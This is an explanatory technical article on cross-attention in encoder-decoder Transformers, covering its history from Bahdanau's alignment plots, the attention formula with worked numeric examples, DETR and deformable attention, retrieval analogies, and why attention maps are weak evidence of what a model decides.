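# Cross-attention in Transformer decoders, and whether its attention maps explain what a model decides

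## Encoders, decoders and why attention joins them

The Transformer is the type of neural network behind most current systems for language, speech and images. Some Transformers have two parts, an encoder and a decoder, and cross-attention carries information from the first to the second. The encoder turns an input such as a sentence, a recording or a photograph into a set of vectors (lists of numbers). The decoder produces the output, such as a translation or a list of the objects in the photograph. For each piece of output, cross-attention computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every encoder vector, and the decoder receives a blend of the vectors in those proportions.

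The attention weights are easy to draw over the input as a heat map, called an attention map. People often use this map to explain why a model wrote a certain word or reported a dog in a certain corner. Whether the highlighted region really explains the output depends on what the encoder's vectors contain and what else reaches the decoder, so it helps to know how the encoder and decoder are built.

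### From words, sound and pictures to vectors

For text, a program first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer, used a single list of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. Each token had a vector of 512 numbers, which training adjusted. The model added a second vector to each one to encode the token's position in the sentence, because the network would otherwise have no information about word order.

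Sound takes more preparation. *VISAI OpenSpeech* (Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a speech recogniser for Thai, English and Chinese. Its software measures the energy in 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window, then moves the window forward by 10 milliseconds and measures again. Three filtering layers then shorten the sequence eightfold, so each vector covers 80 milliseconds, which is shorter than most syllables. A 30-second clip, the longest the model takes at once, becomes about 375 vectors.

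When the input is an image, a convolutional network slides small filters across it to compute a vector for each cell of a grid. *DETR*, the first widely used Transformer for finding objects, flattens the grid into a sequence and feeds it to the encoder, as *Where, How, and When* (2026) explains. The encoder's output, still one vector per cell, is the feature map.

From here on, the network treats all three kinds of input alike. Each slot in the encoder's output is an encoder position, whether it began as a word piece, a slice of audio or an image patch.

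### Layers and the running vector

The encoder and decoder are both stacks of layers. A layer takes in one vector per position and outputs one vector of the same length per position, and the next layer repeats the operation with its own learned weights. Vaswani and colleagues used six layers in each stack. An encoder layer has two steps. The first, self-attention, updates each position's vector with information from the other positions in the same sequence. The second, a small feed-forward network, transforms each position's vector separately.

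Both steps compute a change and add it to the vector they started from, which is called a residual connection. If a position holds (2, 1) and the step computes (0.5, −1), the position goes on with (2.5, 0). (The 2017 design also rescales the sum each time.) A decoder layer has three steps, because cross-attention comes between the other two, so a six-layer decoder makes eighteen such additions to every vector, six of them from cross-attention. That alone is reason to be a little careful about crediting the output to any single step.

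A decoder generates text one token at a time. It takes the prefix, which is the output produced so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the prefix and runs the decoder again.

### One vector for a whole sentence

The first neural translation systems had encoders and decoders but no attention between them. They used recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and update a state vector at each step. The decoder received only the encoder's final state. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014), that state consisted of 8,000 numbers, whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

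In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) tested a smaller network of this kind on English-to-French translation and found that it did worse on long sentences. They scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The network scored 20.99 on sentences of 10 to 20 words and 13.92 on the whole test set. Moses, a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase, scored 32.00 and 33.30 on the same two sets, so long sentences were not harder for every system. The network turned one sentence about licensed marijuana shops near schools into French about children's rights and a blood-collection business. Cho and colleagues' explanation was that a vector of fixed size cannot hold a long, complicated sentence, so the network loses some of the content to keep the rest.

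That explanation is plausible but leaves things out. Cho and colleagues had trained their network only on sentences of up to 30 words, so longer sentences were also unlike its training data. Sutskever and colleagues improved translation without adding capacity by feeding in the source sentence backwards. BLEU rose from 25.9 to 30.6, and long sentences no longer caused trouble. Their explanation, which they called incomplete, is that reversal puts the first source words next to the first words of the translation, where training can more easily find the connection. The distance between a word and its translation was therefore part of the problem.

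### The decoder looks back

A decoder with direct access to every source word avoids both difficulties. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept one encoder vector per source word in the system they built for *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Two recurrent networks, one running forwards and one backwards, computed these vectors, so each represented a word and its context. Before the decoder produced each French word, a small network scored every source vector against the decoder's current state. The softmax function turned these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the decoder received the weighted sum of the source vectors.

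When both networks were trained on the same data, with sentences of up to 50 words, adding attention raised BLEU from 17.82 to 26.75. A version with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, still beating the single-vector network trained on longer ones. The better of the two attention models showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more. A single vector could also work well. Sutskever and colleagues' single-vector network, which read source sentences in reverse, scored 30.59 on the same test set, ahead of the 28.45 that Bahdanau and colleagues reached with attention after much longer training. But Sutskever's network was four layers deep and had a larger vocabulary, so comparing the two scores reveals little about the effect of attention.

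Bahdanau and colleagues also published four plots of the weights. Each has English words along one side and French words along the other, with a square for each pair that is lighter where the weight is larger. Most of the light squares lie on the diagonal because the two languages mostly keep the same word order. They leave the diagonal where the order differs, as in "European Economic Area". The French begins with "zone", so the weight jumps ahead to "Area" and then moves back one word at a time. When "the man" becomes "l'homme", the weight for "l'" falls on both English words. Bahdanau and colleagues thought this sensible because the choice of French article depends on the noun after it.

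The plots were striking because nobody had given the network a dictionary or told it which words correspond. According to Bahdanau and colleagues, they show which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word". The habit of reading attention weights as explanations goes back largely to this page. The plots are decent evidence that the weights tend to fall where a bilingual reader would put them, though they cover only four sentences. The claim about importance is stronger, and supporting it would require changing the weights, or the source words under them, and checking whether the French changed. The explanation of "l'", for example, fits the plot but could still be false.

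### What the Transformer kept and what it added

In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent networks but kept the decoder's attention to the source. This mechanism, which they named "encoder-decoder attention", is now usually called cross-attention. They put it in every decoder layer, with eight parallel attention computations, called heads, in each. Bahdanau and colleagues had one set of weights to plot per output word, whereas a six-layer Transformer with eight heads per layer has 48 sets.

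The Transformer uses self-attention instead of recurrent networks to let words in a sentence affect one another. Self-attention already existed, but until then researchers had mostly used attention together with recurrence.

Take the English sentence "The door is closed" and its French translation, "La porte est fermée". All three places where a Transformer uses attention have something to do here:

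- In the encoder, self-attention lets the vector for "closed" draw on "door" and "is", so that it can come to stand for the state of a door rather than for, say, a closed question.
- In the decoder, self-attention lets the position that is about to produce "fermée" draw on the prefix, "La porte est". The feminine ending can come from there, because "porte" is feminine and the English word "door" has no gender at all. A mask blocks any view of later words.
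- Cross-attention lets the same decoder position draw on the encoder's four vectors. The meaning "closed" has to come this way, since nothing in the prefix contains it.

So self-attention works within one sequence, and cross-attention works between two: the decoder's vectors determine the weights, and the weights fall on the encoder's vectors. No mask applies to cross-attention, because the whole source sentence is available from the start. An attention map over the English sentence shows the cross-attention weights and nothing else. If the model gets the ending of "fermée" from "porte", no amount of brightness over "closed" will show it. (The example shows which routes are open. Which of them a particular model uses is something one has to test.)

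Vaswani and colleagues, too, suggested that self-attention might make models easier to interpret as a "side benefit", and they printed examples of heads whose weights seemed to follow grammar. They made this suggestion only about self-attention.

### Where cross-attention is in use in 2026

Speech recognition is probably where cross-attention is strongest. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, counted the decoders of open speech recognisers in October 2025. Transformer decoders were the most common, with 26, of which 18 belonged to OpenAI's Whisper or models derived from it. Another 20 used CTC, which labels each slice of audio directly and needs no cross-attention. The four most accurate systems for English, however, had a pretrained language model as their decoder. In March 2026 the older design returned to first place when Cohere (2026) released an encoder-decoder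 model with cross-attention and reported an average of 5.42 wrong words per hundred, the lowest on the leaderboard at the time. Chaksangchaichot's recogniser has both a CTC output and an attention decoder on one encoder, so the two can be compared directly. On Thai, CTC gets 15.23% of characters wrong and the attention decoder 13.79%. Before a short extra round of training to stop it from repeating phrases, the attention decoder was slightly worse than CTC, at 15.66%.

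In translation the two designs now exist side by side. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) at Meta built one system of each kind, both for about 1,600 source languages. They also roughly repeated the 2014 experiment with their encoder-decoder model, which started with a single vector per sentence before they switched it to cross-attention over all encoder positions. On one standard test the score (chrF++, which counts overlapping characters and words) rose from 49.74 to 50.12, and to 50.92 once they had trained encoder and decoder together. The extra training may account for part of this gain. The gain is small next to the nine BLEU points of 2014, and suggests that a large modern encoder can pack far more into one vector than the networks of 2014 could.

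Object detectors descended from DETR also use cross-attention, but their decoder starts from a fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries, rather than a prefix of words. It turns each query into either a labeled box or a "no object" prediction. *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (2026) describes layers that alternate between self-attention among the object queries and cross-attention from the queries to the image.

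Image generators have been moving away from cross-attention. In earlier ones, each position in the developing picture used cross-attention to take in information from the encoded prompt. Most of the leading models now put prompt and picture into one sequence and apply self-attention to the whole; *TIDE* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. The prompt and picture then affect each other, so the vectors for the prompt change as the picture develops. Among video generators, Wan2.1 has a separate cross-attention layer for the text and CogVideoX does not, according to *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026).

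Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, report that the best recent models for answering questions about images also rarely use cross-attention and instead insert the image vectors among the text vectors. In their comparison, cross-attention needed less memory in training (about 40 gigabytes against 52) but did clearly worse on charts and documents. Researchers are still interested in cross-attention because inserting images takes a lot of computing resources. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViCA*, found that text and image interact usefully in only a few layers, and they propose a design that uses the image only in cross-attention.

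Most chatbots have no cross-attention for text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GPT, Llama and Qwen as decoder-only models, with no encoder or cross-attention layers, and *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes Gemini the same way. Both describe model families in general and do not give the makers' specifications for the chatbots on sale at the end of 2026, so for closed models the claim is likely but not certain. In a decoder-only model, the user's question and the answer form a single sequence, so a heat map over the question shows self-attention weights. Part of the total weight usually falls outside the question, on the words of the answer so far.

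## How cross-attention computes its result

In a model that does have cross-attention, every weight on the map comes out of one short formula, which Vaswani and colleagues gave in this form:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are matrices, or tables of numbers. Each decoder position has a row in Q, its query. Each encoder position has a row in K, its key, and a row in V, its value. The model compares queries with keys to set the weights, then uses the weights to blend the values. The small T means that K is transposed, so its rows become columns and the multiplication pairs every query with every key. Each query and each key contains d numbers.

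### The matrices and their shapes

Queries, keys and values come from learned projections, which multiply a vector by a matrix adjusted during training. In the 2017 model, every decoder and encoder vector has 512 numbers. One 512-by-64 matrix turns a decoder vector into a query of 64 numbers, and two more matrices of the same size turn an encoder vector into a key and a value. Because the key and the value come from different matrices, a position can have a key that matches many queries and a value whose numbers are all close to zero.

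Suppose the decoder has 6 positions so far and the source sentence has 10 tokens. One head then works through these steps:

| Step | Calculation | Rows × columns |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vectors | X | 6 × 512 |
| Encoder vectors | Z | 10 × 512 |
| Queries | X times the query matrix | 6 × 64 |
| Keys | Z times the key matrix | 10 × 64 |
| Values | Z times the value matrix | 10 × 64 |
| Scaled scores | QKᵀ / 8 | 6 × 10 |
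| Attention weights | softmax of each row | 6 × 10 |
| Output of the head | weights times V | 6 × 64 |
| Eight heads side by side | outputs joined end to end | 6 × 512 |
| Result | joined outputs times the output matrix | 6 × 512 |

An attention map is a picture of the 6 × 10 table of weights, or of one row of it. The size of the final result doesn't depend on the number of source tokens. It matches the size of the decoder vectors in the first line, so the model can add the two.

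All the decoder layers take their keys and values from the same encoder output, though each layer has its own projection matrices. During translation, a program can therefore compute each layer's keys and values once per sentence and reuse them with a new query for each output word.

### One query, worked through

This example is small enough to work out by hand. Each query and key has four numbers, and each value has two. Values can have a different length because the formula never compares them with queries. The source sentence has two words, A and B, followed by an end-of-sentence token, E, so the encoder has three positions. The query is (2, 1, 0, 0).

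The score for each position starts as the dot product of the query and that position's key, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For A, with key (2, 0, 0, 0), this gives 2×2 + 1×0 + 0 + 0 = 4. B's key, (0, 2, 0, 0), gives 2, and E's key, (2, 2, 0, 0), gives 4 + 2 = 6. Each dot product is then divided by the square root of the key's length. The keys have four numbers, so the divisor is √4 = 2, and the scaled scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for E.

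Softmax raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score. The results are 7.39, 2.72 and 20.09, which total 30.19. Dividing each by the total gives the weights 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The weights always add up to 1, so one position can gain weight only if others lose it. They depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to all three scores would leave them unchanged. Each additional point of difference between two scores multiplies the ratio of their weights by 2.718.

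The head then multiplies each value by its weight, which gives the contribution of that position, and adds up the contributions:

| Position | Scaled score | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.245 | (4, 0) | (0.98, 0) |
| B | 1 | 0.090 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.36) |
| E | 3 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.07, 0.07) |
| Sum | | 1 | | (1.05, 0.43) |

A heat map of this row would be brightest at the end marker, but nearly all of the result comes from A and B. This can happen because cross-attention computes the weights before it uses the values.

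### Why the scores are divided by √d

Without the division, the three scores would have been 4, 2 and 6, and E's weight would have been 0.867 instead of 0.665. The effect is much larger with longer vectors, because the dot product adds up more terms, and sums of more terms spread more widely. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) shows that if all the entries of two vectors of length d are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d and so a standard deviation of √d. For vectors of 64 numbers, the standard deviation is 8, and dividing by 8 brings it back to 1.

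If the raw scores of two encoder positions differ by 8, a typical gap for vectors of this length, softmax without scaling gives them weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. Scaling reduces the gap to 1, and the weights become 0.73 and 0.27.

The lopsided weights are a problem mainly for training, which adjusts a head according to how much the output would respond to a small change in each score. With two positions, a weight w changes with its score at the rate w(1 − w), which is 0.197 when w is 0.73 and about 0.0003 when w is 0.9997. The second head therefore gets a training signal nearly 600 times weaker, and if it favors the wrong position, training will be slow to correct it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a danger early in training.

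Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that this was the reason. They relied on an earlier comparison between dot-product attention and the attention Bahdanau and colleagues used, in which a small network computes each score. The two performed about equally with short keys, but with long keys the small network did better than unscaled dot products. Vaswani and colleagues kept the dot products because computers multiply matrices very fast. The assumption of independent entries is reasonable for a network with random starting weights, but not for a trained one, where queries and keys have adapted to each other. A trained head can still produce large gaps between scores and very concentrated weights.

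### Eight heads, one sum

In each layer, a single head gives each decoder position one weighted average of the source vectors. If the position needs the meaning of one source word and the grammatical number of another, the head has to average the two. Eight heads can each use different weights. Because each head works with 64 numbers instead of 512, Vaswani and colleagues estimate that all eight together take about as much computation as one full-size head.

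The model joins the eight outputs end to end and multiplies them by the output matrix. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, write the same operation in a way that is more useful for anyone interested in explanations. They cut the output matrix into strips, one for each head, and the result becomes a plain sum:

result = sum over heads of (output strip × sum over positions of (weight × value))

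With 8 heads and 10 source tokens, the result is the sum of 80 vectors, one per head and position. Each head's strip of the output matrix can enlarge that head's output or shrink it to almost nothing. Vectors from two heads can also point in opposite directions and cancel out. These effects don't change the attention weights, so an attention map doesn't show them.

Finally, the residual connection adds the result to the decoder's vector. In the worked example, if the output matrix left (1.05, 0.43) unchanged and the decoder's vector were (3, −1), the position's new vector would be (4.05, −0.57).

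### Object queries

The same arithmetic works for an image once the image is turned into a list. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the detector DETR and includes sample code that runs on an image 800 pixels high and 1,200 wide. A convolutional network shrinks each side by a factor of 32, which leaves a grid of 25 rows and 38 columns. A projection then cuts the 2,048 numbers in each cell to 256. Finally, DETR lays the rows end to end, giving the encoder a list of 950 positions.

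Flattening loses the layout, since the last cell of the first row and the first cell of the second become neighbours in the list although they lie at opposite edges of the picture. Attention also doesn't depend on the list's order, so shuffling the list leaves each cell's weight unchanged. DETR compensates with vectors that encode location, which it adds to queries and keys but not to values.

In place of a prefix, DETR's decoder has 100 object queries of 256 numbers each. They are part of the model, like its projection matrices, and are the same for every image, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conditional DETR V2*. The decoder's vectors start at zero, and the model adds the object queries to them whenever it forms attention queries. In the first decoder layer, the attention queries are therefore identical for every image, and only the keys can make the attention maps differ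 between images. From the second layer on, the decoder's vectors contain information from the image, so the attention queries also vary with the image.

*MDETR* (2021) describes object queries as slots for the model to fill with detected objects. No slot is tied to a particular object in advance. In training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one slot, choosing the set of pairs with the smallest total error in class and box. Every leftover slot is trained to output "no object", so if two slots predict the same dog, one counts as wrong. Self-attention among the slots lets the model avoid such duplicates. Carion and colleagues found duplicates among the predictions of the first decoder layer, where the slots had not yet exchanged information about the image, and far fewer in later layers. Average precision, the standard score for detectors on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 8.2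 points from the first layer to the last.

The slots seem to specialise in places and box sizes rather than in kinds of object. Carion and colleagues made a picture with 24 giraffes, and DETR found them all, although no training image had more than 13. When they tiled a picture with copies of one object, DETR found every copy when there were up to about 50. With 100 copies, it found only 30 on average, although it has 100 slots. They attribute this to such pictures looking nothing like the training images.

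Detection does not require object queries. In *Pix2Seq*, Chen, Saxena and colleagues (2021) trained a decoder to write each object as five tokens, four for the edges of the box and one for the class. It scored 43.0, compared with 42.0 for DETR with the same type of convolutional network. But Pix2Seq has five sets of attention weights per object in every head, one for each token, while DETR has only one set, which is a large part of its appeal to people who want to draw attention maps.

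### Folding a row of weights into a heat map

For one object query in one head of one layer, softmax produces a row of 950 weights. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026), a method for explaining detectors through their cross-attention, describes how to turn such a row back into an image. The method cuts the row into 25 pieces of 38 weights and stacks them into a grid. Counting from zero, entry 500 is in row 13, column 6, because 500 = 13 × 38 + 6. Each cell is 32 pixels wide and high, so this entry corresponds to the square that starts 416 pixels from the top of the original image and 192 from the left. The method then enlarges the grid to the size of the original image by interpolation and overlays it in colour.

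The finished picture looks more precise than it is, because its 960,000 pixels are computed from only 950 numbers. The colours can also mislead. If all cells had equal weight, each would get about 0.001, so a cell with 0.02 has roughly twenty times the equal share but still supplies only 2% of the blend. Xiang and colleagues follow the common practice of rescaling each final map from its lowest value to its highest, which makes a map that peaks at 0.02 look as intense as one that peaks at 0.6.

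DETR has six decoder layers with eight heads each, so its 100 object queries produce 4,800 such rows for every image. Carion and colleagues coloured the weights for each detected object and saw that they fell mostly on extremities such as heads and legs. They guessed that the encoder had already separated the objects, and that the decoder needed only the extremities to determine each object's class and the edges of its box. They based this guess on the coloured images and did not test it by changing the weights.

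### Matching by content or by location

A cell can get a high score for what it contains or for where it is. In DETR the query is the sum of a content vector c and a location vector p, and the key is likewise a sum, c′ + p′. Leaving aside the projections, which do not affect the point, their dot product has four parts:

(c + p) · (c′ + p′) = c·c′ + c·p′ + p·c′ + p·p′

The first part compares content with content and the last compares location with location, while the two in the middle compare one with the other. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional DETR for Fast Training Convergence*, blame this mixture for DETR's slow training, which takes 500 passes over the data. The content query has to learn to match contents and locations at the same time. In their own detector, Conditional DETR, they join the content and location vectors end to end instead of adding them, and the two middle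 parts disappear:

score = c·c′ + p·p′

Softmax turns this sum into a product, because e raised to a + b equals e to the a times e to the b. A cell's weight is therefore proportional to its content factor times its location factor. For example, suppose a model has to locate the left edge of one of two cows. The hoof at that edge scores 3 for content and 3 for location, a hoof of the other cow scores 3 and 0, and the grass beside the first hoof scores 0 and 3. The totals are 6, 3 and 3, so if these were the only cells, their weights would be 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. With either term alone, the hoof at the edge would tie with one of the other cells. *Box-DETR* (2023) calls the location term a soft mask.

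Meng and colleagues drew the two parts separately, and a real picture of cows showed much the same thing. The content maps lit up similar regions on both animals. The location maps showed bands along the sides of one animal's box, and the combined maps kept only the edges of the right cow. Of the eight heads, four covered the four sides of the object, one covered a small patch inside it, and the remaining three duplicated others. The head for the inner patch followed its location map almost entirely. A bright spot in that head is poor evidence that the model recognised anything there, since the cell got its weight mostly for being in the right place. (The value it hands over may still matter a great deal. Meng and colleagues suspect that it contains enough information to identify the object.)

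The two terms in the sum are called "content" and "location", but they don't completely separate the two kinds of information. To form a location query, Conditional DETR encodes a reference point in the image and multiplies the encoding by factors that it computes from the decoder's current vector. From the second layer on, that vector holds information that earlier layers took from the image, including an estimate of where the object's edges are. Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the content query also picks up spatial information and that they keep the name for convenience.

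The separation helped training. After 50 passes over the data, Conditional DETR scored 40.9, while DETR scored 34.9 after 50 passes and 42.0 after 500. The new location query accounts for four of the six points gained, and the other two came from other changes, including a different classification loss and an increase to 300 object queries. Location seems to have mattered little in the later layers of the original DETR, whose score fell only from 34.9 to 34.0 when Meng and colleagues removed the location vectors from the second decoder layer onward.

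One likely reason is that DETR keeps the location part of its queries, the object query, the same through all six layers, even as the model revises its estimate of where the object is. In *Guiding Query Position and Performing Similar Attention for Transformer-Based Detection Heads*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2021) encoded the latest predicted box and used it as the next layer's location query. With this and a few borrowed improvements, DETR reached 42.0 in 50 passes. The bright area in its maps also moved, layer by layer, from the centre of the object out to its boundary.

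### Deformable attention

Zhu and colleagues addressed the slow training differently. They attributed it to the number of cells, because every cell starts with nearly the same weight and the model takes a long time to learn to concentrate on a few. Detecting small objects requires finer grids, which have even more cells. Deformable DETR uses four grids of different fineness, with almost 20,000 cells in total for an image of 800 by 1,200 pixels. Its decoder samples a few points per query instead of weighing every cell.

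The model first computes a reference point from each object query, as an initial guess at the object's centre. A single projection of the decoder's vector then predicts four offsets from the reference point and four scores for each head on each grid. Softmax turns each head's 16 scores into weights that add up to 1. The head projects the encoder's vectors at its 16 points to values and takes their weighted sum. The output matrix and the addition to the decoder's vector work as before.

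Sampling points seldom fall on the centre of a cell, so the model interpolates between the vectors of the four nearest cells. If a point lies a quarter of a cell to the right of one cell's centre and half a cell below it, the model gives that cell and the one underneath a weight of 0.375 each, and the two cells to their right a weight of 0.125 each.

In this procedure, the decoder's vector determines where to sample and how much weight each point gets before the model reads anything at those points. There are no keys, whereas in ordinary cross-attention a cell's weight depends on how well its key matches the query. Replacing the encoder's vector at a sampled cell would therefore not change that cell's weight in that layer, but could affect later layers. In the first decoder layer of the basic version, the decoder's vectors contain nothing from the image yet, so every photograph gets the same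 weights and the same sampling points, scaled to its size. A heat map of that layer would therefore show nothing about the photograph's content.

Zhu and colleagues present their method as an efficient variant of ordinary attention, equivalent to it when the sampling points cover every location. The sum does then have the same form, but the weights still come from the query alone. This is a big difference for anyone reading an attention map as a record of what matched what.

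Deformable attention worked very well in practice. Deformable DETR scored 43.8 after 50 training passes and 325 hours of GPU time. The higher-resolution version of DETR needed 500 passes and 7,000 hours to reach 43.3, and it scored lower on small objects (22.5 against 26.4). Part of the improvement came from the finer grids. Of the five DETR-family detectors that Xiang and colleagues compared in 2026, the two most accurate on everyday photographs, Deformable DETR and DINO, both use deformable attention.

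To draw a map for these detectors, Xiang and colleagues place each weight at its sampling point on an empty grid for each scale, then enlarge the grids to the size of the image and average them. Most of the dark area on a deformable map has a weight of exactly zero, because the query took no sample there. In the original DETR, every cell has some weight, so dark areas can still contribute a lot to the blend. For example, 900 dark cells with a weight of 0.0005 each would together supply 45% of it.

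## In what sense this is retrieval, and why it is soft

Finding a number in a phone directory is a hard lookup. The names are keys and the numbers are values, and a caller who looks for a name (the query) finds the one key that matches it and gets that key's value. Cross-attention performs a soft lookup, in which every key matches the query to some degree and every value is returned, weighted by how well its key matches.

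Hard lookup is the limit of soft lookup as the scores are scaled up. In the worked example, the scaled scores of A, B and E were 2, 1 and 3, and the weights were 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 6 gives weights of about 0.12, 0.02 and 0.87. With ten times the original scores, E's weight is 0.99995 and the head returns almost exactly E's value, (0.1, 0.1). Researchers usually describe this as lowering a temperature, a number that divides all the scores before softmax. As the temperature approaches zero, soft lookup becomes hard lookup, and positions tied for the highest score share the weight equally. In this example, hard lookup discards A's contribution, which made up most of the original result.

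The lookup is soft so that it can be trained. A small change in a score usually leaves the winner of a hard lookup unchanged, so it gives no indication of which way to adjust the score. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the memory networks of 2014 returned only the stored item with the largest dot product, and that their successors switched to softmax to make the lookup trainable end to end. Hard lookup is still difficult to train in large Transformers, though workarounds exist for special designs. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained a layer with hard yes-or-no tests by using the slope of a smooth curve in place of the missing training signal.

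### Kernel regression

Nadaraya–Watson regression, a statistical method from 1964, estimates an unknown quantity from known cases. To estimate the price of a new flat, it averages the prices of all the flats sold, with more weight on those that resemble the new one. The new flat's features are the query, the sold flats' features are the keys, and the sold flats' prices are the values. The weight on each sold flat is usually e^(−d²/(2σ²)) divided by the sum of this term over all sold flats, where d is the distance between the query and the key, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

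If all keys have the same length, these weights equal the softmax weights. The squared distance between a query q and a key k is |q|² − 2q·k + |k|². The term |q|² is the same for every key, so it cancels when each weight is divided by the total. When the keys have equal length, |k|² cancels too, leaving only the dot product. Setting σ² to √d then gives the formula for cross-attention.

The keys in the worked example have different lengths, and the two methods disagree. The query (2, 1, 0, 0) is at a distance of 1 from both A's key (2, 0, 0, 0) and E's key (2, 2, 0, 0). Kernel regression gives A and E a weight of 0.42 each and B 0.16. Cross-attention strongly prefers E, whose longer key produces a larger dot product. (A Transformer can get around this. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) proves that softmax attention can reproduce the regression exactly if a suitable nonlinear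 function first re-encodes the data.)

A more important difference for reading attention maps is that kernel regression measures similarity by a fixed geometric distance, whereas attention learns its measure from the answers it has to predict, as *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out. A large weight in the regression means that a flat is similar in size and location, which anyone can check, but a large attention weight means that a query and a key score highly on the learned measure. Finding out what that measure responds to takes further work.

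### Key-value memory networks

*Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (2016) describes a question-answering system that separates looking up from reading. The lookup compares the question with the keys, and the reading step returns the values. This is the same arithmetic as one attention head, without the division by √d. The paper recommends choosing features for the keys that help match the question, and features for the values that help match the answer. For example, a designer might store "capital of France" as a key and "Paris" as its value.

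This correspondence does not extend to the contents of the memory. People chose the contents of each slot in the 2016 system, so a large weight on a slot points to a known fact. In cross-attention, training determines both the key and the value, and neither has to correspond to anything a person could read.

### Modern Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network is a memory that completes patterns. It starts from a damaged or partial pattern and updates it repeatedly until it settles, ideally on the nearest stored pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues designed a version for continuous numbers with this update rule:

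new state = sum over stored patterns of (weight × pattern), with weights = softmax(β × pattern · state)

With β equal to 1/√d, this is cross-attention in which the keys also serve as values. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the number of random patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with the length of the vectors, and that the error in recalling a pattern shrinks exponentially as the pattern becomes more distinct from the others. The network settles near the average of all the patterns if none stands out, or near the average of a few similar patterns if those stand apart from the rest.

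In the worked example, the stored patterns are the three keys and the starting state is the query. With the final two zeros of each vector omitted, one update moves the state from (2, 1) to (1.82, 1.51). After further updates it settles at about (1.74, 1.74), which is near E's key (2, 2) but shifted towards the other two keys.

A Transformer layer performs only one update. It also returns values from a separate learned matrix, so finding the right key does not guarantee what the matching value contains. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) therefore limits the match to a single head whose projection matrices leave vectors unchanged. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) looks for a more general link and treats self-attention as a limiting case of a wider family of Hopfield networks. Ramsauer and colleagues, who take the comparison with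 memory most seriously, used their theory to classify the heads of Transformers. They found that heads in early layers mostly average over everything and heads in higher layers mostly average over subsets, so many heads are not retrieving a single item.

### A lookup that cannot fail

A search of the phone directory can end with no match, but softmax cannot, because its weights add up to 1 whatever the scores. If A, B and E all score −10, each still gets a third of the weight. The brightness in every map therefore adds up to 1, even when nothing in the input is relevant to the query.

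*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) suggests that this constraint is a poor fit when a model should "attend to nothing", and describes ways around it. One is to add 1 to softmax's denominator. Three scores of −10 then give weights of about 0.00005 each, while E's weight in the worked example falls only from 0.665 to 0.644. In GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, each head learns the size of the added term. Without such a term, a head can still learn to put unneeded weight on a null token, a position whose value vector is close to zero.

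Because the lookup is soft, its result may also match no stored item. The worked example returned (1.05, 0.43), which is not the value of A, B or E. Mohsenvand gives a case where this does harm. On a map of 49 towns, a layer has to find the shortest route from a start to a goal through one of the other 47 towns. A soft lookup returns an average length of 7.4 roads, which no route can have. A hard lookup returns the correct answer, 6 roads, and finds five towns that tie for it.

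A blend is less of a problem when the values are long vectors. Later layers learn to work with blends, and two vectors of several hundred numbers often overlap so little that a later layer could recover both from their sum. But two bright spots on an attention map still represent one mixed vector, and the map doesn't show whether the model later used both parts.

### Focus thins as positions multiply

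Suppose one position has a scaled score of 5 and all the others have 0. Since e^5 is about 148, the position's weight among 10 positions is 148 / (148 + 9), or 94%. Among 100 positions it is 60%, and among 1,000 it is 13%, although the query and the matching key are the same. For the weight to be 94% among 1,000 positions, the score would have to be 9.7. The lead a position needs to keep the same weight grows with the logarithm of the number of positions.

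Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than δ, no weight among n positions can exceed e^δ/n. They showed that such a δ exists for any standard Transformer with a fixed vocabulary, so the attention of every head that covers the whole input must eventually spread out as the input grows.

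How soon that happens depends on δ. The same researchers gave a file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and measured δ, the spread of scores, in each head. The average was 5.7, which would keep every weight below about 7% in a head that weighs all 4,000 tokens. The largest was 14.8, for which the theorem sets no useful upper limit on the weights at this length. Gemma's heads perform self-attention, but the theorem also applies to cross-attention because both use softmax.

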